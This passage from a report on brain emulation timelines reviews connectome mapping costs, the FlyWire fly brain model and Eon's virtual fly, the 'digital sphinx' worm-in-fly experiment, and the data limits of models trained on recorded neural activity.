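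The map's purpose determines how complete it must be. In the sample, 96.5% of the connections between an axon and a target cell consist of a single synapse. A few are far stronger, and one axon makes 53 synapses on the same neighbour. The team found more of these strong connections than chance would produce, and thinks it probably undercounted them because the software had left many axons in pieces. A map for a generic emulation could include them at the right overall rate, but a map for a personal emulation would need to place each one correctly, since they may well be part of what that person has learned.

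Pooling partial maps from several people might make a generic emulation cheaper, but wiring differs from person to person. Shapson-Coe and colleagues point out that even among worms with identical genomes, about 40% of the connections between neurons differ between animals. Human brains presumably vary much more, though nobody has measured by how much at this scale. Modellers would have to find general rules for how types of neuron connect and generate a plausible brain from those rules, rather than simply average different people's wiring.

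### When a human map might be affordable

No leader of a major connectomics project seems to have published a date for a complete map of a human brain. Jeff Lichtman and Viren Jain, who led the work on the cortex sample, present it as evidence that human tissue can be mapped, but give no year for a whole brain. In April 2026, Michał Januszewski, one of the cortex paper's lead authors, still described mapping any whole mammalian brain as far out of reach. Robert McIntyre's five-year plan at the 2023 workshop included a human scan, but his company preserves brains and does not map them.

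Extrapolating the past fall in the price per neuron gives rough dates for a human map. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the price fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. It therefore fell 165-fold in some 39 years, halving every 5.3 years. A human map for $100 billion would cost $1.16 per neuron. If the price kept halving at that pace from $100 in 2025, it would reach that level around 2059. It would reach about one cent per neuron, the price needed for a $1 billion map, around 2094.

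These dates could be too early because mammalian neurons are larger than those of a fish larva. If the calculation starts from the $1,000 that Schons gives for proofreading one rodent neuron, each date is about 18 years later.

They could also be much too late. A mouse map for $100–400 million would cost $1.40–5.70 per neuron. If someone completes one in the 2030s, the price per neuron would have to fall by at most another factor of five for a human map to cost $100 billion, which could happen between the 2030s and about 2050. Even then, a project would need several years to build its instruments and several more to scan the brain. The date of the first mouse map at that price is a better guide to the human date than the long-run trend. If the mouse map costs ten times its target, the human map would come decades later.

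A human map would still be hard to fund at $100 billion. The entire BRAIN CONNECTS programme has $150 million over five years, and its largest mapping project, led by Harvard, appears to have lost some support when NIH priorities changed in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues think a working emulation of a mouse is the event most likely to attract very large sums for human work. If they are right, researchers would have to turn a mouse's wiring map into a working emulation before a human map could start, even if imaging were cheap.

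## What whole-brain models of the fly and worm have shown

Nobody has a complete wiring map, or connectome, of a mammal's brain, so nobody can measure how long it takes to turn one into a working model. The best evidence comes from two much smaller animals. Scientists published a connectome and a rough working model of the adult fruit fly's whole brain on the same day in October 2024. They have had a connectome of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but still have no convincing emulation. These cases suggest that a mouse emulation could come soon after a mouse connectome, as with the fly, or take decades, as with the worm.

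### The FlyWire map

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the FlyWire connectome, which covers 139,255 neurons from one female fly and 54.5 million synapses between them. Another group had already imaged the brain with an electron microscope and released the images. The FlyWire team realigned them, traced the neurons with software, and built an online system where people could correct the tracing. Fly laboratories first proofread the neurons they were studying. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge then proofread most of the rest, with help from volunteers.

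The map also includes the neurotransmitter (chemical messenger) that each neuron is predicted to release, which suggests whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it signals to. Researchers have sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types. They can find many of these types again in living flies and switch them on or off, so modellers can test a prediction about a particular cell.

Two gaps in the map affect any model built from it. The connectome includes only about 42% of the roughly 130 million synapses that software detected in the brain. Most of the others are probably on fine twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. The map also stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains only part of each of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the cord.

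The team compared FlyWire with an earlier map of about half of another fly's central brain. The number of cells of each type and the strong connections mostly matched, but the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells, varied much more. One fly's map may therefore be good enough for a generic emulation, but an emulation of a specific individual would depend on the details that differ between flies.

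### A brain model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a network of very simple spiking neurons. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. When neuron i fires, it changes the voltage of neuron j in proportion to

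s × n × W,

where n is the number of synapses from i to j, s is +1 if i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the effect of a single synapse. W is the model's only free parameter. The team took the other electrical properties from earlier studies of flies.

The model contains 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the number in the final map, because the team used an earlier version. This share is just above the 90% threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole" brain. Most of the neurons missing from the earlier version were light-sensing cells in the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

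Shiu and colleagues focused on feeding because the map contains the whole circuit, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons that move the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube). When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100. The result therefore depends on the fly's real wiring, although a random shuffle is a weak comparison because it destroys nearly all the brain's organization.

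Earlier experiments had studied ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. Live flies need five of the ten to start feeding normally. For three of these five, silencing the cells in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20%.

The most informative test was a new experiment in living flies. The team used light to activate each of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region and recorded whether the proboscis moved.

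| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87%, because most cell types do not move the proboscis. It is more impressive that 10 of the model's 11 predictions of movement were correct, and that it identified 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis. The result also depends somewhat on how fast the team made the cells fire. At 200 spikes per second instead of 50, the model made five more false predictions of movement.

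The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would discourage a fly from feeding but would not stop it from responding to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed this.

For grooming, the team activated the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae in the model. Activity spread to a small set of neurons that earlier researchers had identified as the antennal grooming circuit, and the model correctly reproduced the circuit's responses to different types of touch neuron. This was a good independent check, because the grooming and feeding circuits don't overlap.

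### What the fly model leaves out

The model's neurons are all silent until the experimenter activates some of them, whereas many neurons in a living brain fire all the time. This probably explains why the model fails to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in living flies. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting a second neuron that normally inhibits a third, which drives MN9. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

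The model also predicted that a cell type called Usnea was neither necessary nor sufficient for feeding, but flies do need it to feed. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond a synapse and change how other neurons behave. In Usnea cells alone, they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides, and the flies fed as poorly as when the cells were silenced. The wiring map was probably correct, but it didn't show neuropeptide signalling.

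The model has no neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond), and its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Shiu and colleagues also say its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. On the scale Zanichelli and colleagues use to compare models, it would rank high for the share of neurons included but at the "pure simulation" end for learning and neuromodulation. It is best described as a simulation of the whole brain whose feeding and grooming circuits sometimes respond correctly through the same mechanisms as a real fly's.

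### Eon's virtual fly

Philip Shiu now heads engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains. He also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Dots beside the fly light up to show activity in a model of its brain.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team combined existing models. The brain is mainly Shiu's 2024 model. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape based on X-ray scans of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the body to the brain, calculates the brain's response, and uses it to control the body.

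| Behaviour | What the brain model does | What the added parts do |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activates a few descending neurons for speed and steering | A controller trained to imitate real flies moves the legs |
| Grooming | Carries signals from the antennae to descending neurons for grooming | Virtual dust starts the signals, and a controller moves the forelegs |
| Feeding | Carries signals from taste neurons to MN9 | The body model turns MN9's activity into feeding |

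The team set by hand how strongly the senses activate the brain and how strongly the brain influences the body. They read out only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. A second published model supplied activity in the visual system, which Eon calls "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The simulation also leaves out hunger, which affects how a real fly responds to sugar.

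Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives the clearest criticism of the demonstration. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short program that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The brain model may still select behaviours realistically, as Shiu's earlier tests suggest, but the video can't show whether it does.

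Eon's publicity went much further than its technical account. Michael Andregg, its chief executive and one of three people behind the wiring-based project at the 2024 Berkeley workshop, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called the model "a copy of a biological brain", as Gizmodo reported, and denied that it was a reinforcement-learning program imitating biology. His description is fair for the brain model but misleading for the whole simulated fly, because the walking controller learned by imitating real flies.

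The accuracy figures in the publicity are also hard to interpret. According to launch text reproduced by Human Progress, Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This almost certainly refers to the 101 correct predictions out of 106, which concern one movement of the proboscis. The Verge reported that Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without making clear what it measured. This could refer to the 10 correct predictions out of 11, but that is a guess.

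Other supporters of brain emulation objected to the word "upload". Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed definitions and tests of success. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. But Preserving Hope points out that Shiu's 2024 model would then already have been a partial upload, before Eon gave it a body.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. BRAIN CONNECTS hopes to have scanned only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then. Eon would have to complete a connectome much faster than anyone else expects to, or build its emulation from partial data. In M2now's *Flies In The Machine*, Wissner-Gross says that the team is still collecting the wiring maps and recordings it needs, and that the mouse is meant to prepare for human-scale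 emulation.

TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Wissner-Gross reportedly put "mind migration" to the cloud 5 to 10 years away, between 2031 and 2036. The summary misspells Eon's name, so it may not report his estimate precisely. If it does, the whole range falls before 2039, the already optimistic date implied by the Berkeley workshop. Eon doesn't seem to have published any calculation behind either date.

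The fly demonstration doesn't support the launch post's claim that the mouse is now a question "of scale, not of kind" (copied to a mailing list by Clark, 2026, in *The First whole-brain emulation*). Eon could use a finished connectome, decades of research on which fly neurons control which behaviours, and a body that could already walk. No finished connectome exists for the mouse, and much of the mouse behaviour people would want to reproduce depends on learning, which the fly model leaves out.

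### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic walk reveals little about the brain model behind it. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons.

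The system worked as follows:

1. The fly body had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its joints. The team connected them at random to the worm model's 82 sensory neurons.
2. Activity spread through the worm's 302 neurons according to its real wiring. The team didn't train this part.
3. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs.
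4. The team trained this last network by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many small changes and keeps those that earn a higher score. The score rewarded movements that matched recordings of walking flies.

Signals from the fly's legs drove the worm model's activity, so it rose and fell with each step. The trained network could learn to use that rhythm even if the worm's neurons had no sensible role in walking. The team suggests that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

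Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence of emulation. An observation supports a brain model only if it is much more likely when the model is right than when it is wrong, and a trained controller can make the body walk in either case. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, from the Janelia Research Campus, describes an earlier example, a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a network trained to copy the movements of real flies. Shiu's original shuffling test is better evidence than any of these videos, because the real wiring activated MN9 every time and the shuffled wiring almost never did.

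The sphinx's trained network produces leg movements from the activity of the worm's motor neurons, whereas Eon's brain model sends a few commands to a controller that can already walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's account mentions imitation learning and connections set by hand. In both systems, the detailed skill of walking comes from outside the connectome.

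The journal eLife's three reviewers agreed with the warning but thought that *The digital sphinx* needed more work. The first asked the team to test its claim about random networks by shuffling or replacing the worm's wiring. Without that control, the experiment shows that an absurd brain can produce a good walk, but not that the brain's wiring is irrelevant. The second and third pointed out that walking may be an unusually easy case. Worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring may already be suited to producing the kind of signal that walking needs. The third reviewer also doubted that the model was scientifically meaningless, and asked how researchers could recognize a bad model if they had not deliberately built one.

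That last question matters most for emulation, since nobody will knowingly build a mouse model that is wrong. One way to answer it is to shuffle the wiring. Another is to activate or silence the same neurons in the model and the animal, and compare the effects. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding, but nobody has done it for all of a fly's behaviour.

Eon doesn't appear to have published a formal reply to the sphinx experiment. Shiu told The Transmitter that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Srinivas Turaga, who works on fly models at Janelia, said Eon hadn't released enough detail to show whether its fly was more accurate than a random network. Eon says it is drafting a framework for measuring how faithful an emulation is. The framework would help if outside researchers could apply it.

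### Why there is still no digital worm

The best-known argument against short timelines is that biologists mapped the worm's roughly 300 neurons in 1986 and still can't emulate it, so a map of 70 million neurons might not be enough to emulate a larger brain.

The usual reply is that the worm's wiring map was only a small part of the data modellers needed. The map was also less complete than people often assume. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the original team combined sections from five animals, including a larva and a male. Estimates of each connection's strength, based on synapse size, came only in 2019.

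Recording neurons in a living worm is difficult. The worm's brain bends and stretches as it crawls, so software has to track the moving neurons. To measure a neuron's voltage directly, researchers must cut through the worm's tough skin and hold it still, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. Scientists first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, but they had no reliable way to identify each glowing neuron in an image until 2021.

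Recordings of the worm's brain are still short and incomplete. One of the largest studies, published in 2023, recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of about 60 freely moving worms. Each session lasted 16 minutes and captured fewer than two images of the brain per second. No one has released a large dataset that covers 90% of the worm's neurons.

Worm neurons are also harder to model in one respect, because most of them seem to communicate with gradually changing voltages instead of spikes. Modellers therefore can't just reuse the simple spiking neurons of Shiu's fly model. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to model the cells in detail. But researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's voltage), so the project had to estimate others from different animals. Its virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli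 and colleagues describe, the body sends no sensory signals back to the brain.

BAAIWorm, a more recent model, does connect the brain, body and surroundings in a loop. Zanichelli and colleagues credit it with simple sensory processing and a realistic zigzag movement. This is progress, but as with the sphinx, realistic movement alone can't show that the neurons work as they do in a worm. Brunton and colleagues used BAAIWorm's method to set the strengths of the worm connections in their sphinx.

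### Signals that the wiring map misses

A 2023 study by Randi and colleagues, often called the signal propagation atlas, is the strongest evidence that wiring alone isn't enough to predict how signals travel. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light while recording the others. Signals between the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured often differed from what the wiring map predicted.

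Much of the difference came from signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor, even if no synapse connects the two cells. The atlas suggests that neuropeptides, which many biologists think of as slow, also carry many of the worm's fast signals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and that researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor.

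Peptide signalling makes emulation harder but not hopeless. If researchers know which neurons release each peptide and which have receptors for it, they can add a second network of possible chemical connections to the wiring map. Expansion microscopy might help collect this data. Modellers would still need to know how far each peptide spreads, how quickly it acts, and what it does to the receiving cell.

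Nobody knows whether these signals matter as much in a mammal as in a worm. Worms have very few neurons and may rely unusually heavily on chemical signals to produce varied behaviour. But the Usnea result suggests that neuropeptides also matter for a basic fly behaviour, and mammals use them too. A forecast based only on the time needed to map synapses is probably too early.

### What this means for mammals

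The difficulty of recording from worms explains much of the forty-year delay, but recording a whole mouse brain is harder still. Researchers can record about half of a worm's neurons at once, compared with 1–2% of a mouse's. They could also measure signals between thousands of pairs of worm neurons directly. A mouse has about 5 quadrillion such pairs, so modellers would have to infer almost all of the signals between them from anatomy and molecules. This explanation for the delay therefore supports earlier dates for small animals much more than for mammals.

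The fly model is the best reason for optimism. It shows that researchers can sometimes work out what a neuron does from synapse counts and predicted transmitters, with very little fitting to recordings. It also suggests that a first rough model of a mouse brain could appear within months of a connectome, rather than decades later. Sandberg's 2014 model allowed for a very long and uncertain period of neuroscience between a scan and a human emulation. The fly result is a reason to shorten the estimate for the first part of that period, in which researchers get a model running and use it to make useful predictions.

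It provides much less evidence about the later part. Feeding and grooming are simple, mostly innate behaviours with well-known inputs and outputs. The model doesn't have to remember anything, handle an unfamiliar situation, or behave differently when the fly is hungry, and these abilities are central to a human emulation.

Experts disagree even about the fly. Schons expects a fly emulation within years, while Preserving Hope says that before Eon's announcement, many fly neuroscientists thought an upload was probably decades away. These views may differ partly because "upload" suggests a perfect copy, while an emulation can be less exact. But a forecast of a mouse emulation by 2028 is not credible if the fly brain, which has only 140,000 neurons and is completely mapped, might still take decades.

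The Allen Institute puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away", with work on smaller animals as the route. The fly and worm results are compatible with that estimate but can't narrow it much. A fly model would justify an earlier date if it could predict the activity of neurons across the brain, including after researchers silenced cells or changed the fly's internal state. The evidence would be stronger still if the model's rules then worked in a larval zebrafish without much refitting, because modellers of a mouse or human brain will have to rely on rules learned from other animals.

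## Models trained on brain activity as a shortcut

In the activity-trained or "lo-fi" approach, researchers train a large network on long recordings of activity and behaviour without mapping the wiring, whereas the fly model started from a complete wiring map and used hardly any recordings. If this approach worked for people, researchers would not have to slice a human brain, proofread its neurons, or infer from anatomy how its synapses behave. Participants at the 2024 Berkeley workshop therefore gave it their shortest estimates, four years for a mouse and seven for a human. Those estimates depend on how much activity researchers can record and how much of a brain a network can learn from it.

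### From imitating brains to "neural emulators"

*WBE and DRL* (Gwern, 2018) described an early version of the idea, developed from a suggestion by a Reddit user called starspawn0. Its goal was a middle way between training AI from scratch and emulating a brain neuron by neuron. Developers would use brain scans, electrical signals from the scalp and eye movements as extra training data. For example, they might record many people's brains while showing them the same pictures, adjust a network slightly so that its internal activity better matched one person's brain activity, and then repeat this with the next person. The network would gradually learn what human brains have in common.

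Gwern stated that a model trained on brain activity would imitate an average brain rather than emulate one. Gwern considered it quite plausible that such imitation could produce AGI long before anyone emulated a brain, but also acknowledged that ordinary training on more data would probably work better for most tasks.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists several experiments in which researchers trained image-recognition networks to match recorded brain activity more closely. One group used the responses of about 8,000 mouse neurons to 5,100 pictures, and reported a 22.5% gain in a network's accuracy on noisy images. But most of these groups compared their networks with ordinary ones, not with networks trained to resist bad inputs. Mineault and colleagues simulated the missing comparison, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. Training another network to imitate it raised accuracy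 on deliberately misleading inputs from 45% to 62%, while training directly on such inputs reached 68%.

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, made a much stronger claim. Catalin Mitelut is a neuroscientist whose work on activity-trained models Foresight has funded. In his account, neuroscientists usually look for the rule by which each neuron's state follows from earlier states and outside stimuli, and then for the rule that turns those states into behaviour. He divides the brain into "parcels" instead, which can be single cells or large blocks of tissue, and lets trained networks take the place of both rules:

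w(t) = R(w(t−1), s(t−1)) and behaviour at time t = E(w(t)).

Here w is the activity of the parcels, s is the stimuli, and R and E are the trained networks. Mitelut expects the model to become more accurate as the parcels get smaller and the recordings longer. He argues that with enough data, it would behave just like the animal and might be conscious.

Mitelut's argument relies on the conjecture that behaviour and conscious states depend only on the sequence of activity in the brain, not on what causes that activity. If someone cut the inputs to a small circuit and used electrodes to deliver exactly the signals those inputs would have carried, the circuit would fire as before, and so would the rest of the brain. Mitelut points out that surgeons can already make awake patients see images, feel emotions or want to move by stimulating their brains.

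This evidence is weaker than the conjecture requires. The patient's brain is otherwise intact, and stimulation produces an image or an urge because of how the surrounding tissue is wired. Mitelut himself thinks stimulation very likely engages specific circuits. The thought experiment also assumes that someone knows which signals to deliver. In a living brain, the wiring helps determine those signals in every new situation, so a model without the wiring must learn them from examples. Mitelut cites a theorem that a large enough network can approximate essentially any function. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a limited recording would find it. He accepts that it is an empirical question whether practical datasets are good enough.

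### Counting recordings as tokens

Supporters of models trained on brain activity are encouraged by language models, which learned to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. At the Berkeley workshop, Patrick Mineault said there might be close to enough neural data for similar training. According to Rao, Mineault equated a million hours of recordings with a trillion tokens. That is about 280 tokens per second of recording, or the output of 14 neurons sampled 20 times a second.

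Six months later, Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural data in open archives, a tenth of the million. The largest share comes from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, whom doctors often monitor continuously for a week. Recordings of single neurons in animals add up to about 3.3 million neuron-hours, equivalent to recording a million neurons for just over three hours. Ten datasets contain more than 94% of those neuron-hours.

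Mitelut counts tokens differently. He suggests recording 15 rodents continuously for two years, with each brain divided into 128 parcels and each parcel sampled 1,000 times a second. He counts each sample from a parcel as one token, which gives about 120 trillion tokens, and compares this total with an estimate of the text used to train GPT-4. The recordings would total about 263,000 hours, far less than Mineault's million, but Mitelut counts 128,000 tokens per second, about 460 times as many as Mineault.

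Token counts are therefore a poor guide to whether there is enough data. A recording of a million mouse neurons at 20 samples a second would produce a trillion values in 14 hours, but 14 hours in the life of one mouse contain far less variety than a trillion tokens of text. Many neurons fire together, and a signal sampled every millisecond hardly changes from one sample to the next. Mitelut's parcels are also very coarse. A mouse brain divided into 128 parcels would have about 550,000 neurons in each, on average.

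### Predicting the mouse visual cortex

A better guide is how quickly real models improve with more data. The best evidence on this comes from the visual cortex. Researchers show an animal pictures or videos, record its neurons, and train a network to predict each neuron's response. The network has a shared "core" that learns how the region processes images, and a separate "readout" for each neuron that combines the core's outputs into a prediction. Researchers can train the core on several animals and then fit only the readouts for a new animal.

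The best-known model of this kind is from Wang and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which describes an earlier version, reports that they trained the core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With that core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes did without it. Though trained on natural videos, the model also predicted responses to artificial stimuli such as moving patterns and visual noise. It must therefore have learned something that mice share, and not just memorized the recordings.

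The model succeeds at the narrow task of predicting how neurons in one part of a mouse's brain respond to a supplied video. A model of the whole brain would also have to determine where the mouse looks and what it does next.

Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies of visual areas to estimate how much recording such models need. They measured the share of "explainable" variation that a model predicts, which leaves out the random variation in a neuron's response when it sees the same picture again. This share follows the curve

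share explained = σ(a log t + c),

where t is the recording time, a and c are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 100%. The table shows how much recording they think a model needs to reach 80%.

| Visual area | Recording time |
|---|---|
| Macaque primary visual cortex | 3 hours |
| Mouse primary visual cortex | 8 hours |
| Macaque V4, a later stage of processing | 26 hours |

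A recording session with modern electrodes lasts up to about four hours. Mineault and colleagues conclude that two or three hours should be enough for good models of individual neurons in visual areas, if researchers train the models' cores on data from many sessions and animals. They call their estimates a best case because the test pictures in these studies were generally similar to the training pictures.

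Improving the core takes far more data than improving the readouts. For one set of mouse recordings, the constant a was 1.13 for the readout but only 0.15 for the core. Going from 80% to 90% of the maximum raises the ratio of explained to unexplained variation from 4 to 9, or 2.25-fold. With natural logarithms, the readout would need 2.25^(1/1.13), or about twice as much data. The core would need 2.25^(1/0.15), or about 220 times as much. These constants come from only one study, and groups can pool recordings from different neurons and animals to train the core. Even so, the constants suggest that a nearly complete model of one region would need enormous datasets. Later regions would probably be harder to model, since they do more processing and depend more on the animal's internal state.

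Researchers have also begun to study what happens inside these models. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) analyzes Wang and colleagues' model as a neuroscientist would analyze a brain, and examines whether its modules have counterparts in the mouse visual system. Responses to different stimuli formed only weak clusters in the first module, the encoder. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) also examines the internal representations of models of the primary visual cortex. This work matters for emulation because a network can predict a neuron's activity correctly through steps that the mouse's brain doesn't take.

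### Whole zebrafish brains and fly vision

The larval zebrafish is the best animal for testing this approach on almost a whole brain, because researchers can record about 80% of its neurons at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests how well models forecast the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish from their recent activity. The first models beat naive baselines but left a lot of room for improvement.

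ZAPBench is especially useful because researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish. They will then be able to add the wiring to a forecasting model and measure how much the predictions improve. A large improvement would be strong evidence against skipping the wiring map. A small one would be harder to interpret, because a model might forecast familiar activity a short time ahead without the wiring but still need it to predict how the fish responds to something new. Zanichelli and colleagues count benchmarks that can use both recordings and wiring among the signs that the field is maturing.

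Modellers of fly vision have already shown how much wiring can contribute. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the known connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They didn't know the neurons' electrical properties or the synapses' strengths, so they estimated these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity. The model's neurons nevertheless responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

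In this case, knowing the wiring and the task largely removed the need for recordings. The method should work best for circuits with one clear task, such as detecting motion. It will be harder to apply to much of a mammal's brain, where nobody knows exactly what task a region performs.

Networks trained on behaviour can also resemble brains. Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to make a virtual rat's body move like a real rat's. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, activity inside the network was strikingly similar to activity in the rats' movement circuits. This is better evidence of resemblance than realistic movement alone, which even the digital sphinx achieved with a worm's brain. But it doesn't show that the network and the rats produce movement by the same mechanism.

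### The recording gap

Even the best recordings in mammals cover only a small part of the brain. The table compares a recording of a million neurons at 20 samples a second with what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse or human at 200 samples a second.

| | Neurons | Samples per second | Values per second | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large current recording | 1 million | 20 | 20 million | – |
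| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion | 700-fold |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion | 860,000-fold |

The rate of 200 samples a second is the cap that Zanichelli and colleagues use to compare recording methods, and nobody has shown that an emulation would need exactly that. The difference between 200 and the current rate of 20 accounts for a factor of ten in each gap, and the number of neurons accounts for the rest. The rate of 20 is also only an example. Calcium imaging, the method that reaches a million neurons, often runs at 1 to 30 samples a second, so the mouse gap could range from about 470-fold to 14,000-fold.

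The gap for humans is much larger than 860,000-fold because the million-neuron recordings come from mouse cortex. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from very small regions. Even if they could record 1,000 neurons at 200 samples a second, they would need to record 86 million times as many to cover the whole brain.

Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes. If these trends continue, they expect imaging to reach 10 million neurons in 2035 and electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be commonplace by then. If the imaging trend continued beyond that, researchers could record a whole mouse brain around 2040 and a whole human brain around 2056. With electrodes, the dates would be around 2100 and 2155.

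The imaging dates are probably too early. They depend on researchers being able to keep recording more neurons without losing speed or signal quality, and to image human brains the way they image mouse brains. Light scatters in brain tissue, so deep regions are hard to image. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that physics may eventually limit how many neurons anyone can record at once.

Supporters can reply that a model may not need recordings of every neuron. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rises and falls together, recording one is almost as good as recording all of them. Researchers call the independent patterns needed to account for the activity its "dimensions". Mineault and colleagues estimate about 30 dimensions for the worm, hundreds for the larval zebrafish, and between 10,000 and a million for the mouse.

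If the low mouse estimate is right, a recording of a million neurons might capture most of the important patterns. But researchers find more dimensions as they record more neurons, and the number grows roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.91, where N is the number of neurons recorded. The steepest growth came from a mouse study. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would have about 48 times as many dimensions as a million of its neurons, so the recording would capture only about 2% of them. The true number may be higher, because an animal held in place in front of a screen uses only part of what its brain can do.

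### What recordings may never show

Recording more neurons would not solve every problem, because different networks can produce the same recordings. Suppose a researcher records neurons A and B and finds that B always fires just after A. A may excite B, or an unrecorded neuron C may excite both, reaching A slightly sooner. A network trained on the recording can end up with either wiring and predict the recorded activity equally well. The two wirings produce different activity only when something changes. Silencing A, for example, would stop B from firing if A excites it, but not if C does.

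Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have proposed running such tests systematically on the worm's neurons. A mouse has far too many pairs of neurons to test them all, though well-chosen tests might reveal general rules.

Another problem is that recordings can miss rare situations. A laboratory mouse may never meet a predator, raise young or find its way home in the dark, so recordings of its brain reveal little about what the brain would do in those situations. Mineault and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which can fail in rare but critical situations that their training data barely cover. They suggest placing the model in a virtual body and training it further on tasks missing from the recordings. This could make the model more capable, but the extra training would reward any method that completes the task, including methods the animal's brain doesn't use.

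Longer recordings in richer surroundings would help more. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, Mitelut described a project at New York University that records rodents' natural behaviour over several weeks. He also proposed a kind of Turing test in which a model would have to reproduce an animal's natural behaviour well enough to pass as that animal. Most brain recordings are far shorter. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, they cover at most about a hundredth of the animal's lifespan.

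Memories are the hardest case. A recording shows a memory only if the subject uses it or if it affects other activity in a way the model can detect. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 290,000 waking hours in 50 years. A recording of 1,000 hours would cover about 0.3% of that, and most of the person's memories would probably never come up. A language model trained on a diary has the same problem, although brain recordings contain much more information.

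The model would also need to keep learning. Mineault and colleagues describe current models of visual areas as static snapshots assembled from several animals. They expect models that learn, or that represent one individual, to need more data, but consider the amount hard to forecast. A model trained on brain activity might therefore resemble a typical mouse or person long before it could emulate a particular individual.

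### Combining activity with wiring

Many of these problems are easier if researchers also have a wiring map. In the example above, a map would show whether A has a synapse onto B. A map can also rule out most possible connections. The fly connectome has 139,255 neurons, so about 19 billion one-way connections are possible, but fewer than 1% of them would exist even if each of the roughly 130 million detected synapses linked a different pair. A network trained only on activity has to learn which connections exist from the data, and may never do so.

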